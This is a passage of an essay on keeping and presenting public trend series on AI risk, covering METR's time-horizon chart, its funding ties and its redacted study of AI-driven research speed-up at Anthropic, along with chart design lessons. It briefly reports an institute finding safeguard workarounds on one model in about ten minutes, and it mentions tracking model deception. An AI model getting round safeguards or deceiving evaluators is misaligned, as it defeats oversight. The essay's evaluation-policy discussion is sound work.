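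On some tests, more capable models scored as less safe. More capable models almost always scored higher on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where a lower score counts as safer. Two measures of the same trait could also differ in how closely they tracked capability. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for being right more often, so it improves as models become more capable even if their calibration doesn't. A measure of calibration error alone was only weakly correlated with capability.

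A safety test that correlates highly with capability adds little to a capability series, though it can still be useful, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects. MASK, a later honesty test led by the same first author, largely avoids this problem because knowing more facts doesn't by itself improve the score.

People who want to raise the alarm can be just as selective. In January 2026, someone who wanted a frightening number could have quoted METR's 89-day doubling time instead of its 196-day one.

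### Who pays the measurers

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR as an independent monitoring group. METR produces the main capability series and much of the other evidence people cite about AI risk, so it matters a good deal how independent it is.

METR doesn't accept payment for assessing models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens are worth money, that METR's staff of about 35 is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research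 center with some of them. People also change jobs, and the notes to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, list an Anthropic affiliation for work done at METR.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded a RAND program that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof, and this is the weakest part of the case. The point about social ties is much stronger, since an accountant with similar ties to a client might well have to step aside.

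However, METR's published work does not look beholden to AI companies. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and noted that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence.

Organizations that measure AI risk can also benefit from alarming results. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly to track whether AI is speeding up its own development, and donors would probably lose interest if the answer were no. METR's record is fairly good here too. Its *June August 2025 progress report* highlighted an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, a result that skeptics have readily quoted.

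Other evaluators have similar ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none of the money came from the companies themselves. Disclosure at least lets readers take such funding into account, so anyone who keeps a trend series should publish these figures every year.

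### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's investigation of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic tests how far trust can go. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

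| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

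Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because, according to METR, the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had accepted redactions before, but they mattered less. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions in its 2025 report on GPT-5 didn't affect the report's conclusions.

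METR disclosed other weaknesses. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions.

An outsider can reasonably accept that METR's staff saw the data and believe what they wrote. The figure of 1.9 deserves less confidence. It comes from an index that, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up is real, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models can argue for a single jump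 with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up deserves the least confidence, because so much of the evidence for it is secret.

A calculation shows how much the redactions weaken METR's report as evidence. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 30% chance that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and that METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because ambiguous data misled its staff. METR's report should then raise the skeptic's estimate to 56%. If critics had examined the evidence and found it sound, the chance that METR would report a doubling that hadn't happened might be only 10%, and the estimate would rise to 79%.

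Some evidence suggests the study isn't simply alarmist. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Anthropic's public statements were also more cautious than its private ones, a difference that only people with inside access could have noticed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

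Six weeks before the study appeared, Cotra, who works at METR, argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. The study is probably the best evidence available on its question, but it is still mostly opaque judgment.

### Three possible keepers

A nonprofit with inside access, a government institute, or a body run like a statistical office could keep the record.

| Keeper | What it can see | Who can hold results back | Main weakness |
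|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with inside access, such as METR | Unreleased models, internal data, staff | The company, by redacting them | It needs the goodwill of the companies it judges |
| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Models before and after release, by agreement | The government and, in part, the companies | Ministers can change its purpose |
| Statistical office (none exists for AI) | Whatever the law requires companies to supply | Nobody, if the law fixes the release date | It may be slow to change its methods |

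The AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. It estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. But it also reported good news about safeguards. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This compares only two models, but skeptics should want whoever keeps the record to be willing to publish such results.

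The institute depends on agreements with companies, though not on donors or free tokens. Its report gives trends without the task-by-task results an outsider would need to recalculate them. It also belongs to a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic.

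Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is the closest to a statistical office. They wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core data, while universities and companies did some of the work. Their precedent was a 2019 test of face-recognition software by NIST, the US standards agency. The test covered more than a hundred systems and included 1,200 pages of technical analysis. They also predicted that if governments didn't act, private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited their own ends. Clark was already at Anthropic, so this was partly a warning about companies like his own.

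They did not, however, want governments to have privileged access to companies' information. Officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy. That limit was sensible in 2021, but a body that followed it now would miss the unreleased models that provide part of the evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic. Governments could instead require companies to answer confidential surveys, as many already do for employment and prices, and publish only the totals. But with so few frontier developers, totals don't hide much about each company. If two companies supply most of a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn roughly what the other reported.

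Official statistics are also vulnerable to political interference. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced key staff at the national statistics office, and the official inflation rate soon fell well below private estimates. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation two to three times the official figure. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it reported weak hiring. A legal guarantee of independence helps, but Cavallo exposed Argentina's false series by collecting prices independently.

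### Secret tests and open data

Keeping some tasks secret is the best protection against training on the test, but it also prevents critics from checking those tasks. Skeptics can't judge whether the tasks are fair, whether the completion times listed for humans are right, or whether the record keeper chose the tasks to produce a dramatic curve.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. Even with perfect security, METR would have to send its private tasks to whoever runs the model it is testing. It uses outside hosts for downloadable models only if those hosts keep no data, but a closed model's host is the company that has a stake in the score.

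The keeper could reduce the conflict by releasing tasks gradually. It might hold 200 secret tasks. Each year it would publish 40 of them, chosen at random, with all the results on them, and write 40 new ones. Critics could then check whether the published tasks were fair and whether models had done about as well on them as on the rest. If a model solves half the tasks, chance alone would make its result on 40 of them vary by about eight percentage points either way, so a small bias would take several years to detect, though a large one would show up sooner.

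The keeper should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks, scoring rules and results on the day it finishes each evaluation. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing a single character of the file changes the code. When the keeper later releases the file, anyone can confirm that nobody has altered it.

Publishing on a fixed schedule addresses selective publication. The record keeper would announce in advance which models qualify, perhaps the newest from each of the six largest developers, and publish results on set dates. If a company refused access, the table would show a blank beside its name. This would cost more than METR's present approach and would sometimes produce estimates that METR's staff don't much like, which they could publish with a warning.

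Argentina shows that separate instruments are a good defense against a biased record keeper, but they have to be independent. The AI Security Institute's doubling time of eight months for cybersecurity tasks is encouragingly close to METR's long-run figure of about seven. But METR lists the institute as a partner and runs its tests on the institute's software, and both measure the sort of work that companies train for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as inside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis of the company's internal index.

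Critics on the design board could guard against the choice of flattering or alarming measures. Each could have the right to add a measure that the keeper must publish beside its own, and to attach a dissent to any release. They shouldn't have a veto, since a critic could use one to stop the series altogether.

Anthropic could also let two or three such critics read METR's unredacted study on terms like those of national statistical offices, which let approved researchers work with confidential records in secure rooms and take out only results that officials have cleared. The critics could then publish their judgment on whether the hidden evidence supports a speed-up of about two. Other skeptics would still have to trust them, though that is easier than trusting Anthropic or METR. If Anthropic refuses, Congress could demand the full report, as Mowshowitz suggests. The company could also publish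 a fingerprint of the redacted evidence now and promise to release the evidence itself in two years, when competitors would have little use for it.

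## Presenting a series to the public

An honest, open record can still mislead people, because most of them see only a chart copied without its notes. METR's time-horizon chart is the best-documented AI example. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) responded to it with a variant of Goodhart's law, proposing that a measure that becomes a meme loses precision as it gains popularity. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told MIT Technology Review that people "are reading too much into the graph."

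### What people take the chart to show

The hours in an AI's time horizon describe how difficult a task is for people. METR rejects on its website the common belief that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can run unattended for 12 hours. The mistake is easy to make. The New York Times story in The Star, for example, explains that the hours are human hours, but it introduces the chart as an answer to how long agents "could work before getting stuck."

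The same story describes tasks that an agent can "complete reliably", although the usual horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. Faisal left the failures out of a headline in November: "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work." Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can check the result. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes one. Trying the agent first then takes six hours of the person's time on average, because half the time the person still has to do the task. If checking takes five hours, the average is ten and the agent saves no time.

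One contributor to the discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the success rate needed for unsupervised commercial use between 95% and 99.9%. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks some tasks aren't worth automating below 98%, and warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

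METR's tasks are mostly programming, so its chart doesn't measure AI's ability to take over all human jobs. The belief that it does is the first myth on Thompson's list. Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Including the coffee result on the chart would correct the myth faster than a paragraph of caveats.

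A newer problem with longer horizons is that nobody is sure what counts as a month-long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. But Cotra points out that most projects lasting months can be split up too, so they may be several shorter tasks joined together. Kwa adds that such projects usually involve other people, unlike METR's tasks. If a model had a three-year horizon, the chart wouldn't show whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

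### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten to eleven. A logarithmic axis uses equal distances for equal multiples, which makes the step from one hour to two as tall as the step from ten to twenty. The table shows where four models would appear on a chart ten centimeters tall.

| Model | 50% horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
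|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 0.05 cm | 4.7 cm |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.7 cm | 8.2 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The linear version shows almost nothing for six years and then rises steeply, so a reader might conclude that AI progress suddenly sped up in 2025. The logarithmic version shows a fairly steady climb, and the same reader might not notice that the first step added less than four minutes while the last added ten hours.

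The COVID-19 pandemic prompted several experiments on how people read such charts. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the country's death toll, half of them on a linear axis and half on a logarithmic one. They asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. According to their summary on a London School of Economics blog, 84% of the linear group answered correctly and only 41% of the logarithmic group, though both groups were about equally confident. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. On average, it forecast 71,250 deaths a week later, while the linear group forecast 63,429. The actual number was 54,256.

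Romano and colleagues also concluded that the axis changed people's views on policy, but their evidence is much weaker here. When they compared the two groups directly, support for closing businesses and willingness to wear masks were about the same. Differences appeared only after they adjusted for other answers, including how well each person had understood the graph. The axis had affected that understanding, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can create a difference where there was none. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no effect on policy views among 2,500 Canadians, and those who saw no graph answered much the same way as those who did. But more than half of the participants already gave staying at home the highest possible support, so a graph had little room to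 raise it.

A reader of the blog objected that Romano and colleagues had asked questions that suit linear charts, and that logarithmic ones might work better for longer forecasts. Two other experiments support this. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked them to guess the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers guessed too low with linear charts, especially when the axis left room for a much bigger outbreak. They came closer with logarithmic charts, which the researchers had explained beforehand.

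*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 95 students in Vilnius could read values and judge trends on linear and logarithmic charts. When asked to read a value, 86% of the linear group and 42% of the logarithmic group got it right. Many who misread the logarithmic chart saw a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 and answered 500 instead of about 300. When asked which of two outbreaks a third would come to resemble, however, 96% were right with the logarithmic chart and 60% with the linear one. Two slides of explanation and extra axis labels helped a good deal. On one question about the logarithmic chart, correct answers rose from 42% to 96% among computer science students and to 73% among language students.

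Romano and colleagues recommend linear charts as the default for the public. That makes sense for deaths, since each death counts the same. An extra hour of time horizon doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, though a doubling comes closer to doing so on METR's tasks. A logarithmic chart is therefore probably the better main display for time horizons, provided it has many labels in familiar units (one minute, four minutes, 15 minutes, an hour) and a note that each line is four times the one below. A small linear chart beside it would show how much of the increase is recent. Nobody seems to have tested either version on the public with AI data.

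### An estimate between 6 and 98 hours

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 20 February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, or less than one working day to about two and a half working weeks. Eleven days later METR corrected its fitting program, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours (5.3 to 66). Thompson's essay appeared two weeks after the correction and still gave the February figure of more than 14 hours.

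The correction was small compared with the uncertainty, and someone who had read "somewhere between 6 and 98 hours" would hardly notice it. Someone who had read "14.5 hours" would think that METR had got it wrong, especially as the decimal point suggests that METR knew the answer to within a few minutes. Kwa had warned about the previous model, Opus 4.5, that METR's error bars should be taken seriously. METR's estimate was just under five hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5. For the same reason, Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the old record, although headlines about records depend on such differences.

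Wide intervals are hard to draw on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. On the linear chart in the table, the upper end of Opus 4.6's corrected interval would be 55 centimeters up, so a designer would be tempted to cut it off. On the logarithmic chart, the bar is about 2.5 centimeters long, which makes a twelvefold range look modest. The safest remedy is to print both ends beside the bar, in words. Because a dark dot looks like the answer, it also helps to replace the dot and bar with a band that fades toward its edges, as the Bank of England has done for its inflation forecasts since 1996.

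Record keepers may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and less than saying vaguely that a number was uncertain.

### "Hide the decline"

Climate scientists learned how much harm an unexplained chart can do. In November 2009 hackers stole 13 years of emails from the University of East Anglia, home of the Climatic Research Unit, and someone posted them online. In one email from November 1999, the unit's head, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements, and thermometers showed temperatures rising, but many people assumed that Jones was hiding a fall in global temperature.

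Jones had been preparing the cover graph for a World Meteorological Organization report. It showed three estimates of past temperatures, based on tree rings and other natural records. One, by Jones's colleague Keith Briffa, used wood density, which had followed measured temperatures until about 1960 and then fell while temperatures rose. According to the email, which Skeptical Science reproduces, Jones joined thermometer readings onto Briffa's series from 1961 and onto the others from 1981. The graph left out Briffa's falling values after 1960 and did not mark where the thermometer readings began, so readers saw three continuous lines that all rose at the end.

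The missing values mattered for judging the earlier part of the graph, because if tree rings didn't reflect recent warming, they might not reflect warm periods centuries ago either. Briffa and colleagues had discussed the problem in *Nature* in 1998, but people looking at the cover wouldn't have known that.

*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), the main inquiry, found no reason to doubt the scientists' rigor and honesty. But it did find the graph misleading, according to the newspaper The Independent, because the graph didn't make clear what they had done. Russell and colleagues did not object to cutting a series short or joining it to another, as long as the caption or text explained it. A parliamentary committee and a separate scientific panel also found no dishonesty. The episode did not weaken the evidence for recent warming, which came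 from thermometers. Russell's team took less than two days to write its own program to analyze public station data, and got much the same trend.

RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, objected that the inquiry had called the graph an icon when hardly anyone had mentioned it before the theft. That is fair about the graph's influence in 1999, but scientists can't choose which of their old charts will be famous ten years later. Critics did not think the inquiries had settled the matter. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a group that opposes mainstream climate policy, argued that they were hurried and not independent enough of the people under investigation. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues later found that the affair had reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, whom the scientists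 most needed to persuade.

The spliced graph also angered Richard Muller of Berkeley Earth. In a public lecture in 2010, he showed it beside the full data and said there were now scientists whose papers he would no longer read. A caption disclosing the splice in 1999 would have taken almost no effort and prevented this grievance.

An AI chart that joined results from METR's old and new task suites into one line would repeat the mistake, even if the line was accurate. The chart's maintainers should stop the old series where its data end, draw the new one in another color, and show both where they overlap. If they distrust some results and exclude them from the trend, they should still show them in gray and give the reason on the chart.

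### Words for probabilities

The UN's climate panel also standardized its language. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "very unlikely" means at most 10%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This distinction would be useful for reporting time horizons, since METR could reasonably have high confidence that they are growing quickly but low confidence in any one model's figure.

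Readers don't interpret these probability terms as the panel intends. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People everywhere took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range next to the words reduced the error.

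The words are also too coarse for catastrophic risk. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, which includes both one in a billion and the 0.12% given by the median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. People who disagree about whether to act on a risk may be disagreeing about that difference, so a keeper should give the numbers.

### Clocks, composites and surveyed odds

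Instead of several charts, an organization can publish one number meant to sum up the danger. The oldest example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. It began at seven minutes to midnight, moved back to 17 minutes in 1991 and stood at 85 seconds in January 2026. The artist who drew the first clock chose seven minutes because it looked good. A board of experts now sets the time by discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI, with no formula outsiders could apply. The clock did not change during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight.

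IMD, a Swiss business school, started an AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for the arrival of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. A year later the clock was at 20 minutes. At that rate it would reach midnight around the end of 2027, but IMD gives no reason to think that each minute represents the same amount of danger. IMD monitors many news sources, but experts decide how far the hand moves. Neither a skeptic nor anyone else can show that the clock should read 25 minutes instead of 20.

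Clocks like these attract attention, as their makers intend, but it is less clear whether a closer deadline changes anyone's mind. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which American adults read that AI was developing rapidly. They predicted automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed.

A composite index has a formula, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose three AI series all start at 100, and after a year capability is at 150, deception at 60 and incidents at 110. With equal weights, the composite rises to 107. If deception counts for half and the others for a quarter each, it falls to 95. Both versions use the same data, so anyone who dislikes the result can blame the weights. Climate scientists can weight greenhouse gases in a single index because they know from physics how much each gas warms the planet,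 but nobody knows how many points of capability equal one point of deception.

Some surveys ask experts directly for the probability of catastrophe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the chance of such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one, so the wording changed the median more than a year's trend is likely to. The public's answers are even less stable. When the Forecasting Research Institute had people answer in odds instead of percentages, with examples of rare events for comparison, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from a few percent to far below one in a million.

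Studying the same data doesn't produce agreement either. In April the Times reporter asked METR's researchers how likely AI was to start rapidly improving itself this year, and their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. Such surveys are a reasonable record of what experts believe, and it would be news if skeptics changed their minds. But the surveys record opinions, so they shouldn't appear on the same chart as measurements.

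A small panel of separate series is harder to remember than a clock, but people can argue with it productively. The World Meteorological Organization's annual climate reports do this with seven headline indicators, including sea level, ocean heat and carbon dioxide. An AI panel might have four or five charts covering the same years, each with its own units and list of revisions. If capability rose while deception fell, readers would see both. Journalists could still pick the most frightening or most soothing chart, so the keeper should publish the panel as a single image with the charts always in the same order.

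### A model caption

Each chart would then need a caption that still makes sense when someone copies the image. This one is for METR's time-horizon chart as it stood in May 2026:

> This chart shows the length of software task that AI agents complete about half the time. Each point is one AI model. A model at "1 hour" has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person, new to the project, one hour. The AI itself usually takes less time. METR ran each model about six times on each of 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from an older set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval leaves out errors in the human completion times, and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR last revised the series on 3 March 2026, when it corrected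 a fitting error. The correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, including Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours. The chart doesn't show how long AI can run unattended, how well it does other kinds of work, whether anyone can rely on it without checking, or how likely it is to cause harm.

This text is about 150 words, which is too long for many people to read, so the most important parts should also be in the chart. The vertical axis could be labeled "time the task takes a person", and the title should keep the phrase "about half the time". Nguyen and Fithian's plots of AI difficulty against human time should be one click away, with the data.

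In a comment on Romano and colleagues' article, a former newspaper graphics editor advised showing any chart to someone unfamiliar with the work before publishing it. METR could cheaply show its chart to a few hundred people and ask them how long the newest model can work alone, how often it fails and whether it could do their job. If most of them got a question wrong, METR could change the wording and test the chart again.
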